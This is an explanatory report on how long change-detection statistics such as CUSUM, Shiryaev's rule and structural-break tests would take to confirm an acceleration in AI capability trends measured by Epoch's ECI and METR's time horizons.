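# How long it takes to confirm that AI progress has accelerated

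## What it means to confirm that AI progress has sped up

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by testing each new model and plotting the best score so far against the date. The frontier trend is the path of that best score, either across all models or within one company. On the most widely used scales, it has stayed close to a straight line for long stretches, and forecasters extend the line to guess what models will do next year. If progress sped up permanently, the line would bend upwards, but the bend would take time to detect because models arrive one at a time and their scores are noisy. That delay matters most if the cause is AI systems doing a growing share of AI research.

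### The feedback loop

The fear is that AI systems will take over part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments. Research would then go faster and produce better AI systems sooner, and those systems would take over more of the work. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, points to economic models in which this loop produces in months what would take many years at the current rate.

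AI already does some of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude writes much of it. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Even a true gain in productivity would not speed up progress by the same factor, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. Improving the algorithms takes both researchers' labour and experiments, which need computing power of their own. AI multiplies only the labour, by a factor known as the labour uplift. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall rate of progress takes a labour uplift of roughly four to nine. By the same arithmetic, an uplift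 of two would raise the overall rate by perhaps a quarter, which would be hard to detect. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

### Two scales for measuring capability

A single test makes a poor ruler for long trends, since weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, joins many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has one number for its capability, C. Each test (or benchmark) has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which governs how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. The expected score is

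1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. A statistical fit finds all these numbers together from a large table of results, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two tests of equal difficulty: on one, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%, and on the other about 35. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

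A straight line on this scale should mean steady progress, because under the formula each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, wherever the model started. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and Epoch AI reads a change in slope as faster or slower progress. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the scores into a line. They have still fallen near one, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. One weakness of the index is that it combines many different skills into one number. Another is that Epoch AI refits the whole table as results come in, so old scores can shift slightly.

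METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an AI system can manage, based on how long the task takes humans. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed a version with 228 tasks, 29% of which had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate instead. An AI system then tries every task several times. Its chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half. GPT-4's was about four minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the time horizon as the time a system can work alone.

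On this scale, steady progress means a constant doubling time, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis. This choice has some support, because METR compared several curves on models from 2019 to early 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. However, Nguyen and Fithian found that a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A series of quick doublings could therefore come from an easy part of the scale rather than from faster progress.

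The trend's slope can be estimated more reliably than a single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimate for a single new model can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at a doubling every four months.

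### A jump or a bend

A trend break is a lasting change in the slope of the frontier trend, and in this report it always means a rise in the rate of progress. A level jump is a one-time increase, after which progress continues at the old rate. One strong model can be the start of either a trend break or a level jump.

Suppose a new record arrives every two months and beats the last by two points: 150, 152, 154, 156. The next model scores 160. If that was a level jump, later records will go back to rising by two points each, but if the slope has doubled, they will keep rising by four.

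| Record | Old trend | Level jump of 2 points | Doubled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the change | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| 1st after | 158 | 160 | 160 |
| 2nd after | 160 | 162 | 164 |
| 3rd after | 162 | 164 | 168 |
| 4th after | 164 | 166 | 172 |

After one model the jump and the bend predict the same score, and after two models their predictions differ by two points. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the record-holders of spring 2026 extend roughly three points either way. Some of that error probably affects neighbouring models alike, which would make the difference between their scores a little more certain than the scores themselves, but a two-point difference could still be due to chance. Real records also rise less regularly than the ones in the table. Between September 2024 and June 2026, each new record on the ECI beat the previous one by between 0.3 and 6 points. Todd faced this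 problem in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* with Claude Mythos, a strong Anthropic model that might or might not have broken from the existing trend. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for it, so Todd had to rely on outside estimates.

In the table the onset, the date at which the rate of progress actually changed, falls just after the score of 156. The detection delay runs from the onset to the moment when a stated statistical rule signals a change. A signal may still be a false alarm, meaning that nothing has changed. Confirmation comes when the evidence meets a stated standard, so that chance is no longer a serious explanation. (How strict the standard should be is a choice, and a stricter one takes longer to meet.)

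Confirming that progress has sped up does not establish the cause. Attribution means showing that AI doing AI research produced the acceleration, rather than more computing power, more staff or a new training method. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic's safety policy sets two separate conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress": progress must be running, or about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause. The question of cause already arises for a speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 and loosely links to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

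### Watching a record while it grows

An acceleration is hardest to confirm when it is new, because only one or two scores come after the change in trend. An analyst who looks back at 2024 has many later scores to work with.

Analysts watching for an acceleration also test for it more than once. When nothing has changed, a standard test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty if it is run once on a finished record. Repeating the test after every new model adds more chances of error. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Successive tests on a growing record share most of their data, so the figure is lower, about 19% for ten evenly spaced tests on well-behaved data. It keeps rising with more tests, and an analyst who never stops is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Not knowing when the change began raises the false alarm rate further,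 because each test then tries many possible start dates and keeps the one with the strongest result.

Ho and colleagues tested a rule for detecting accelerations on simulated scores. The rule, which fits two straight lines and picks the date where they meet, raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases without any acceleration. They called the method ad hoc and suggested borrowing from the literature on sequential testing, whose rules account for checking the data repeatedly. A common measure of such a rule is its average run length, the average number of observations before it gives a false alarm. Raising the rule's threshold lengthens the average run but also delays the signal when a change is real.

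### Where the delay comes from

The total delay has several parts, and statistics accounts for only some of them.

Acceleration begins inside the companies, where a developer can use a new model for its own research before releasing it. Faster research affects capability scores only once a model built on the results exists. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which also covers unreleased models, so its staff can see a change before outsiders, who have to wait for the release.

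Confirming an acceleration then requires enough new models to distinguish it from chance. How many depends on the size of the acceleration, the noise in the data and the rule used to confirm it, and the time needed to collect them depends on how often models set new records. Epoch AI's data include thirteen record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, one every 53 days on average, with gaps from 16 to 104 days. At that pace, a rule that needs three new records takes a little over five months, and one that needs six takes about ten and a half. Scores from models that set no record can help, but they are weaker evidence about the frontier.

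Measurement and publication add more time. METR says that evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, that publication can lag well behind, and that it skips some models. Epoch AI needs at least four usable benchmark results before it gives a model a score. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's time-horizon plot ended that month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of the two main public scales therefore had no new points for six months, and the change of tasks makes it harder to compare slopes before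 and after the gap.

Attribution may take longest, because the evidence for it lies mostly inside companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a roughly doubled pace of progress there. METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations. More scores would not settle a dispute about the cause, but work on that question can begin before the statistical case is complete. The parts of the delay therefore overlap somewhat, so adding them up overstates the total.

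How useful confirmation would be depends on the warning time, which is the time between confirmation and the arrival of the capability that people want to prepare for. Cotra's naive extrapolation from the pace at Anthropic reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. If an acceleration took twelve months from its onset to reach that point and confirmation took ten, the warning time would be two months. If confirmation took fourteen months, there would be no warning time.

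## The shortest possible delay: sequential tests and CUSUM

Whether confirmation takes ten months or fourteen depends partly on how the analyst tests for a change. Statisticians first studied this problem for factories, where a machine drifts out of adjustment at an unknown time and an inspector wants to notice quickly without stopping the line unnecessarily. They found the best rule for a simple version of the problem and a formula for its delay. The formula roughly estimates the shortest time needed to detect a trend break from capability scores alone.

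### Wald's sequential test

In an ordinary test, the analyst fixes the amount of data in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the analyst check the evidence after every observation and stop once it is strong enough. The test compares two exact hypotheses. For AI progress, one might be that each record-setting model raises the index by 2.5 points on average, and the other that the average is 5 points.

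For each observation x, the analyst works out how likely x is under the new hypothesis, f₁(x), and under the old one, f₀(x). The log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)),

is positive when x fits the new hypothesis better and negative when it fits the old one better. Because of the logarithm, the evidence from independent observations simply adds up. The analyst accepts the new hypothesis if the running sum reaches an upper boundary, accepts the old one if it falls to a lower boundary, and otherwise waits for more data.

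The boundaries depend on the error rates the analyst will tolerate. If α is the chance of wrongly accepting the new hypothesis and β the chance of wrongly accepting the old one, the upper boundary is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower one is −ln((1 − α)/β). *Sentinel lymph node biopsy for breast cancer using methylene blue dye* applies this test to surgeons learning to find a particular lymph node. It treats a failure rate of 15% as acceptable and 30% as unacceptable, with α at 5% and β at 20%, so the boundaries are 2.77 and −1.56. Each failure adds 0.69 to the sum and each success subtracts 0.19. Four failures in a row are therefore enough to conclude that a surgeon's failure rate is unacceptable, while it takes nine successes in a row to conclude that it is acceptable.

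Wald's test assumes that one of the two hypotheses holds for the whole record, but an acceleration starts partway through, at an unknown date. The test would soon accept the old trend and stop if it were run on a long stretch of steady progress. An analyst who ignored the lower boundary and kept adding would do little better, because the sum would sink further below zero with every ordinary model, and after a later acceleration it would first have to climb back to zero.

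### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page fixed this by never letting the sum fall below zero. His CUSUM (for "cumulative sum") starts at W₀ = 0 and updates after each observation:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)).

CUSUM signals a change when W reaches a threshold h. Before a change, ℓ is negative on average, so W keeps falling back to zero. After the change begins, ℓ is positive on average and W climbs.

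The rest of this section uses an illustrative example in which a record-setting model arrives every two months. Growth on the index doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, so the average rise per release goes from 2.5 points to 5. Individual rises are normally distributed around the average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. That noise level is plausible because Epoch AI's 90% intervals of about three points either way imply a standard deviation of 1.8 for one score, and about 2.6 for the difference between two scores with independent errors. The analyst accepts an average of one false alarm per 60 releases, or one every ten years.

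With these numbers, the log-likelihood ratio of a rise of x points is 0.4 × (x − 3.75). It is zero at 3.75, halfway between the old and new averages. The right threshold is 2.38. In the invented record below, the acceleration begins between the fourth and fifth releases.

| Release | Rise in points | Log-likelihood ratio | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | +0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
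| 3 | 1.0 | −1.10 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −0.70 | −1.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.5 | +1.10 | −0.30 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 3.5 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 5.0 | +0.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 4.5 | +0.30 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 6.0 | +0.90 | 1.30 | 2.70 |

The second release seems to show the start of an acceleration, but the third cancels that evidence. The CUSUM signals at release 9, the fifth after the onset. The plain sum has only reached 1.30 by then, because it still includes the deficit from before the change. The chart also gives an estimate of the onset. The change probably came just after the CUSUM was last at zero (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*), which is correct in this example.

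The reset also handles the unknown start date. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that W is the largest sum obtainable from any start date up to the present. Choosing the most favourable start date does not invalidate the test, because the threshold already allows for it.

Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, far too small to see by eye, starting at observation 500. The CUSUM detected it 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1. Extra caution adds fairly little delay, since raising the threshold increases the average time to a false alarm exponentially and the detection delay only linearly (*Online detection of cascading change-points*, 2019).

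### Why no rule does better

No rule is best for every possible onset. For example, a rule that always signals at the tenth release has the shortest possible delay if the onset comes just before that release, but is useless otherwise. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst case, which is the onset date and preceding scores that make the average delay longest. He then looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case average delay among all rules with at least a given average run length.

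According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), this was the first theory of its kind. Lorden proved that the ratio of the CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as the average run length grows. In 1986, George Moustakides proved the stronger result that the CUSUM is exactly optimal at any average run length.

The CUSUM's sum can never fall below zero, so no earlier history can delay the signal more than one that leaves the sum at zero when the change comes (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). If recent models happened to do well before the onset, the sum is already above zero and the signal comes sooner. All the CUSUM delays below assume the worst case, in which the sum starts at zero.

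Moshe Pollak objected that Lorden's criterion is too pessimistic because it is based on the unluckiest possible history, and he suggested averaging over histories instead. Under his criterion, variants of a related rule, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, do slightly better than the CUSUM. This procedure adds up the evidence for all possible start dates, while the CUSUM uses only the date with the strongest evidence. But Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the delays of both procedures follow the same formula to a first approximation, so the dispute matters little for a rough estimate in months.

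A more serious limitation is that the proofs assume independent observations and exact knowledge of how scores behave before and after the change. Real analysts lack this exact knowledge, so they will usually take longer to detect the change.

### The delay formula

The leading formula is

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D,

where D is the information per observation, meaning the average log-likelihood ratio after the change. (Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) The reasoning behind it is short. After the onset the sum climbs by D per observation on average, so it takes about h/D observations to reach a threshold h. And a threshold of h guarantees an average run length of at least eʰ, so ln(average run length) is always high enough.

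For a normal distribution whose mean shifts, D is the square of the shift divided by twice the variance. In the example the shift and the standard deviation are both 2.5, so D is 0.5. The natural logarithm of 60 is 4.09, and 4.09 / 0.5 gives about 8 releases, or 16 months.

That figure is too pessimistic, because the formula is only accurate for very long average run lengths. The guarantee of eʰ is a minimum, and the true run length is usually much longer. David Siegmund found a better approximation, which Bourazas gives as

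average run length ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166.

Here k is half the shift the chart is designed to detect, and both k and h are in standard deviations. The 1.166 corrects for the sum moving in jumps and usually overshooting the threshold. Replacing k with k − shift in the same formula gives the delay. In the example, k is 0.5, so a run length of 60 needs a threshold of 2.38, and the delay is 5.1 releases, or about 10 months. By the same approximation, a threshold of 4.09 would mean one false alarm in about 370 releases, or more than 60 years. The figure of 8 releases therefore comes from a much more cautious rule than the analyst asked for.

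Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, checked Siegmund's approximation against 10,000 simulated runs per case. For a shift of one standard deviation and an average run length of 200, the approximation gave a delay of 7.34 observations, and the simulations gave between 7.31 and 7.46. They report an error of at most 2%, but their results show the approximation is 3–4% too low for a shift of two standard deviations, and the error is larger for bigger shifts. The approximation is still accurate enough when the noise level is itself a guess.

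Changing one assumption at a time gives these delays:

| Case (Siegmund's approximation) | Delay in releases | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| The example | 5.1 | 10 |
| Half the noise | 1.9 | 4 |
| One false alarm per 600 releases | 9.5 | 19 |
| Growth rises by a quarter instead of doubling | 22 | 45 |

Halving the noise cuts the delay by more than half, because D depends on the square of the noise. A tenfold stricter limit on false alarms adds about four releases to the delay. The last row assumes a CUSUM tuned to the smaller change, so it is the best case for an acceleration of that size. By Cotra's arithmetic, a labour uplift of two raises the overall rate of progress by perhaps a quarter. On these assumptions, such an uplift could go unnoticed for almost four years.

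These figures are all averages, and single runs vary a lot. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with a mean delay of about 7.3 observations, the standard deviation was about 4.2, so a delay of a dozen observations was not unusual. The wait for a false alarm varies even more. It has a roughly exponential distribution, so even if the average wait is 60 releases, there is about an 18% chance of a false alarm in the first two years.

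### From a signal to a probability

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common accelerations are, as well as on the average run length. If an acceleration has a 1% chance of starting at each release, a CUSUM with an average run length of 60 will raise a false alarm before any acceleration begins about five times in eight. If the chance is 5% per release, or roughly 25% per year, this will happen about one time in four. Most people would not accept an alarm as confirmation in either case.

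Albert Shiryaev's version of the problem, from the early 1960s, builds this in. The analyst chooses a probability ρ that the change begins at any given observation, and keeps a running probability p that it has already begun. Each new observation updates p in two steps. It first goes up a little, to q = p + (1 − p)ρ, because the change may have started since the last observation. Bayes' rule then adjusts it to

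qL / (qL + 1 − q),

where L is the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) of the new observation. The analyst signals when p passes a set level, such as 95%. Shiryaev proved that this rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

For small false-alarm probabilities, the delay is roughly ln(1/α) / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|), where α is now the probability that the alarm is false. The |ln(1 − ρ)| term shortens the delay because the analyst already expects a change. When ρ is 1%, this term is only 0.01, compared with a D of 0.5 in the example, so nearly all the evidence still has to come from the scores.

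Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule with ρ at 1% and a shift of one standard deviation, the same size as in the example. The average delay was 8.9 observations when the probability of a false alarm was 6%, and 13.9 when it was 0.6%. With a release every two months, those delays are about 18 and 28 months. The formula predicts only 5.6 observations for the 6% case because it ignores the time p takes to climb from near zero.

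Shiryaev's rule is the better guide to confirmation, while the CUSUM better shows how soon a first signal could come. But Shiryaev's rule requires people to agree on ρ. Someone who already expected AI to speed up research would choose a higher value and reach 95% sooner than a sceptic looking at the same scores.

### Does the noise accumulate?

So far we have assumed that the noise in each rise is independent, which makes the score a random walk around its trend. If one model does unusually well, the next one builds on that higher score, and all later scores tend to be higher too. This assumption would be right if the noise came mostly from real advances, such as a new training method that every later model keeps.

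Scores may instead scatter independently around a fixed line, as they do with measurement error. If a model scores three points above the line, perhaps because the benchmarks happened to suit it, its successor's score is unaffected and falls back towards the line.

The kind of noise greatly affects the delay. If growth doubles, the average gap from the old line is 2.5 points after one release, 5 after two and 7.5 after three with either kind. Under a random walk, the noise in the gap also grows, in proportion to the square root of the number of releases. Around a fixed line, the noise stays the same size, so each new score stands out more clearly than the one before.

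The information in the nth score is then (2.5n)² divided by twice the variance, and the total grows roughly with the cube of the number of releases. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015), which aimed to detect wear in aircraft engines, gives the delay as about (6h/Δ²)^(1/3) observations, where h is the alarm threshold and Δ is the change in slope per observation in units of the noise. With a scatter of 2.5 points, Δ is 1, and setting h to ln 60 gives 2.9 releases. The first-order figure falls from about 8 releases to about 3, or from 16 months to 6.

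| Releases after onset | Total information, random walk | Total information, fixed line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 102.0 |

If anything, the comparison understates how much longer detection takes under the random walk. Independent scatter of 2.5 points in each score would make the rises between scores vary by about 3.5 points. If the rises vary by only 2.5 points, as in the original example, the scatter around the line is about 1.8 points and the total passes ln 60 at the second release.

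Both noise models are special cases of a more general result. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, proved that when the evidence per observation changes over time, the shortest possible delay is about the number of observations needed for the total information to reach ln(average run length). Their motivating example was a pandemic, where a new wave grows exponentially. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the average run length, so even a very strict rule adds little delay. A feedback loop in AI research might produce a similar pattern, with growth that keeps rising after the onset. This would be easier to detect than a one-time doubling, but would leave less time after detection.

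Choosing the wrong noise model causes errors in both directions. If the analyst assumes that scores scatter around a fixed line but the noise is actually a random walk, then after twelve releases of steady progress the score will typically be 8.7 points away from the line. That is further than a real doubling of growth would move it in three releases, so the test would repeatedly signal accelerations and slowdowns that never happened.

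The opposite mistake is to look only at the rises from one score to the next, which wastes evidence. This conveniently turns a change of slope into a simple change of average, but it doubles the variance of the noise if the scatter is independent. When Cao and colleagues did this to the readings from one of their engine sensors, a clear upward trend almost disappeared.

Noise can also be correlated without fitting either model. Bourazas describes a CUSUM designed for an average run length of 200. The actual average falls to 38 if consecutive observations have a correlation of 0.5, and rises to 743 if the correlation is −0.5.

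### Why the scores so far cannot settle it

Epoch AI's data may contain too few rises to show whether scores scatter around a fixed line or follow a random walk. Around a fixed line, a lucky high score makes the rise before it larger and the rise after it smaller, so neighbouring rises have a correlation of −0.5. Under a random walk the correlation is zero. An estimate of the correlation from n rises has a standard error of roughly 1/√n. The thirteen record-setting models in the data give twelve rises and a standard error of about 0.29, so an estimate of −0.25 would fit either the fixed line or the random walk well.

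With three dozen rises the standard error would be about 0.17, which is often small enough to distinguish the two extremes. But the noise is probably a mixture of lasting and temporary, because some advances last and benchmarks have measurement error. If the two kinds of noise were equally large, the correlation would be −0.33, only one standard error from the value for a fixed line. The right delay would then be somewhere between the two answers, and we couldn't tell where from the data.

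More refined tests measure how far scores stray from a line over the whole period. But a line whose slope changed once can look very much like a random walk, so an analyst who pools models from before and after the April 2024 speed-up may mistake the speed-up for accumulating noise. Using only the later models leaves fewer than a few dozen to work with. Also, a model counts as a record only if it beats the previous record, so the gains are never negative and don't follow a normal distribution.

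### An uncertain old slope

The calculations also assume that the old growth rate is known. In practice, the analyst estimates it from the same short record. With random-walk noise, an average over twelve rises has a standard error of 0.72 points per release, or more than 4 points a year on a trend of 15 points a year.

If the baseline estimate is 0.72 too low, ordinary progress looks like a mild acceleration, and the average run length in the example falls from 60 releases to 22. If it is 0.72 too high, the baseline absorbs part of the real acceleration, and the delay grows from 5 releases to 8. To keep false alarms to one per 60 releases on average even if the estimate is 0.72 too low, an analyst has to raise the threshold to about 3.9. The delay is then about 8 releases, or 16 months, even if the estimate is correct.

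Not knowing the line matters less with fixed-line noise, because scores at the two ends of a straight line determine its slope quite well. With thirteen earlier models and an unknown line, the information available at the third release after the onset falls by about half, from 7.0 to 3.4, so the total passes ln 60 at the fourth release instead of the third.

More data from before the onset would help, but only if the old trend stays the same for long enough. The new growth rate is also unknown, which requires other methods, such as break tests and regime-switching models.

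### Noise and release dates matter more than the test

The Shewhart chart, an older and much cruder rule than the CUSUM, signals when a single observation is extreme enough, regardless of earlier ones. With a threshold set to give one false alarm in 60 releases, it would signal whenever a model beats the last record by more than 7.8 points. After growth doubles, each release has a 13% chance of doing so, and the average delay is 7.7 releases, compared with 5.1 for the CUSUM. If the noise is half as large, the delays are nearly equal, at 2.2 releases for the Shewhart chart and 1.9 for the CUSUM.

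At the current noise level, switching from this crude rule to the best possible one shortens the delay by about two and a half releases, and the good rules differ from each other by even less. Halving the noise shortens the delay by more than three releases with the CUSUM and more than five with the Shewhart chart.

Release dates limit how quickly any test can detect an acceleration, but how much more frequent releases would help again depends on the noise. With a fixed line, and still one false alarm in ten years, monthly releases would shorten the first-order delay from six months to five, and releases every four months would lengthen it to eight. Under a random walk whose noise builds up with time, more frequent releases would hardly help, because they would split a year's progress into smaller steps without making the year's total any more certain.

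The most direct remedy is to test each model on more benchmarks, which averages out some of the measurement error, but halving that error takes about four times as many independent results. More testing also doesn't remove real differences between models. If one company's training run goes unusually well, its model will score high however carefully it is measured.

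## Break tests and regime-switching models when the new growth rate is unknown

Nobody knows either of the frontier trend's growth rates exactly. The old rate is estimated from about a dozen rises, and the new one could take almost any value. Econometricians have the same problem with inflation and exchange rates, and have developed several methods for handling it.

Not knowing the new growth rate delays detection surprisingly little. A CUSUM test has to be set for a particular new rate, and *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor choice can weaken the test considerably. Lorden's remedy was to choose the smallest change worth detecting and take the strongest evidence for any change at least that large. But even a plain CUSUM with the wrong setting is fairly quick in the standard example, where a record arrives every two months,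 the average rise doubles from 2.5 points to 5, and individual rises have a standard deviation of 2.5. If the analyst sets the test for a 25% increase in growth and growth doubles, Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of 6.1 releases, compared with 5.1 for the right setting. If the analyst sets it for a doubling and growth rises by only 25%, the delay is 25 releases instead of 22.

An uncertain old rate does more damage, especially when the date of the change is also unknown.

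### Searching the record for a break

If the analyst knows when a change might have happened, they can use a simple test, published by Gregory Chow in 1960, that splits the record at that date and compares the two parts. For growth rates, this means dividing the difference between the two average rises by its standard error and squaring the result. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

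When the date of the change is unknown, the analyst can compute the break-test statistic for every possible date and keep the largest, but the threshold then has to be higher. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives the distribution of this largest statistic when nothing has changed. For a change in a single growth rate, the 5% threshold is about 8.7.

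The search for a break has to leave out both ends of the record. A break just before the latest release leaves only one rise from which to estimate the new growth rate, so the estimate is very noisy. If the search came ever closer to the ends, the largest test statistic would keep growing with the length of the record even under steady progress, and no fixed threshold would work. Andrews recommends leaving out 15% of the observations at each end when there is no better guide, according to the manual page for *estat sbsingle*, the Stata command that runs the test.

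The test excludes the latest 15% of the record, so it cannot place a break in the most recent data, where a new acceleration would be. With twelve rises before the onset, the true date becomes a candidate after three more releases, or six months. With 36 earlier rises it takes seven releases, because 15% of a longer record covers more models. A large change in the excluded data can still raise the statistic for an earlier date, but the ordinary rises after that date dilute the effect.

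*Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* proposes tests that work wherever the break falls. These tests remove the exclusion, but the shortage of data remains and is the bigger problem here. In the standard example, with twelve rises before the onset and n after it, the typical statistic at the true date is about 12n/(12 + n). It passes the threshold of 8.7 when n is about 32, so an even chance of detection takes more than five years. With a known date, six releases would be enough. Looking only for accelerations lowers the threshold to about 7.1 and the wait to about 18 releases. The typical statistic never exceeds 12, however long the analyst waits, because new releases don't make the estimate of the old average more precise.

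In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method compares every division of the record into segments of at least a minimum length, picks the one with the smallest total squared error, and tests whether adding another break would improve the fit by more than chance. The ECI may already contain a break in April 2024. A test that ignored it would compare new releases with a mixture of two growth rates, and would find a later acceleration too easily. But the minimum length also applies to the last segment, so this method, too, can't place a break near the end of the record.

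### Testing only the latest releases

A different test, from *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews 2003), is designed for changes near the end of the record. The period after the change can be as short as one observation.

The method compares the latest data with earlier stretches of the same length. To test the last three rises, the analyst adds up how far they exceed the old average, does the same for every earlier run of three, and checks whether the latest total ranks in the top 5%. The method only requires the earlier record to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same throughout, whereas Chow's test needs independent, normally distributed errors. *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests* (Andrews and Kim, 2003) extended the method to trending data and used it to test whether the usual relation between countries' interest rates broke down in the Asian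 financial crisis of 1997.

AI's record is too short for this ranking to work well. With twelve earlier rises, the newest would be the largest of the thirteen by chance 7.7% of the time, so no single rise could reach the 5% level. Reaching that level would take nineteen earlier rises, or just over three years of releases.

Even with a long record, the test often misses a real change at first. In the standard example, it would detect the doubling 26% of the time after one release, 53% after three and 79% after six, if the analyst picked the right start date. These figures assume the test is run once, rather than after every release.

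### Monitoring with a widening boundary

In *Monitoring Structural Change*, Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) designed rules for analysts who test again after every new observation. These rules limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, for example, 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. Page's CUSUM with a fixed threshold limits only how often false alarms happen.

The analyst first estimates the old average from a training period of m rises. After k more releases, the analyst adds up how far the new rises have exceeded that average, and signals when the sum crosses a boundary. Fremdt (2013), in *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure*, uses this standard form of the boundary:

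cσ√m × (1 + k/m) × (k/(k + m))^γ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of a rise, and c sets the chance of a false alarm. The setting γ, between 0 and ½, lowers the early part of the boundary relative to the rest, which helps catch changes that come soon after monitoring begins. The boundary has to widen because random errors build up in the sum, and any error in the old average is added again with every release.

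Aue and Horváth (2004), in *Delay time in sequential detection of change*, derived the whole distribution of the delay, where most earlier theory gave only its average. If the change comes soon after the training period, the delay is approximately normal for large m. When growth rises by Δ per release, the centre of the distribution is about

(cσm^(½−γ) / Δ)^(1/(1−γ)).

When γ is zero, the delay is cσ√m/Δ, so halving the noise σ halves it. As γ approaches ½, the delay becomes proportional to the square of the noise, as in the CUSUM formula.

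Fremdt calculated the detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation and a 10% chance of a false alarm. With m = 100 training observations and γ = 0, the delay is centred on about 16 observations, with a standard deviation of about 4. With γ = 0.45, it is centred on about 8. Increasing m to 1,000 raises these delays to about 52 and 9, because the boundary moves out as m grows, which spreads the permitted false alarms over a longer period.

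In the standard example, twelve training rises are too few for Aue and Horváth's formula because it treats 1 + k/m as close to one. Solving for the point where the average sum meets the full boundary is better. With γ at zero and a 10% chance of a false alarm, c is 1.645 and the delays are roughly as follows.

| Ordinary releases before the onset | Delay in releases | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
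| 0 | 11 | 22 |
| 6 | 16 | 33 |
| 12 | 22 | 43 |
| 24 | 33 | 65 |

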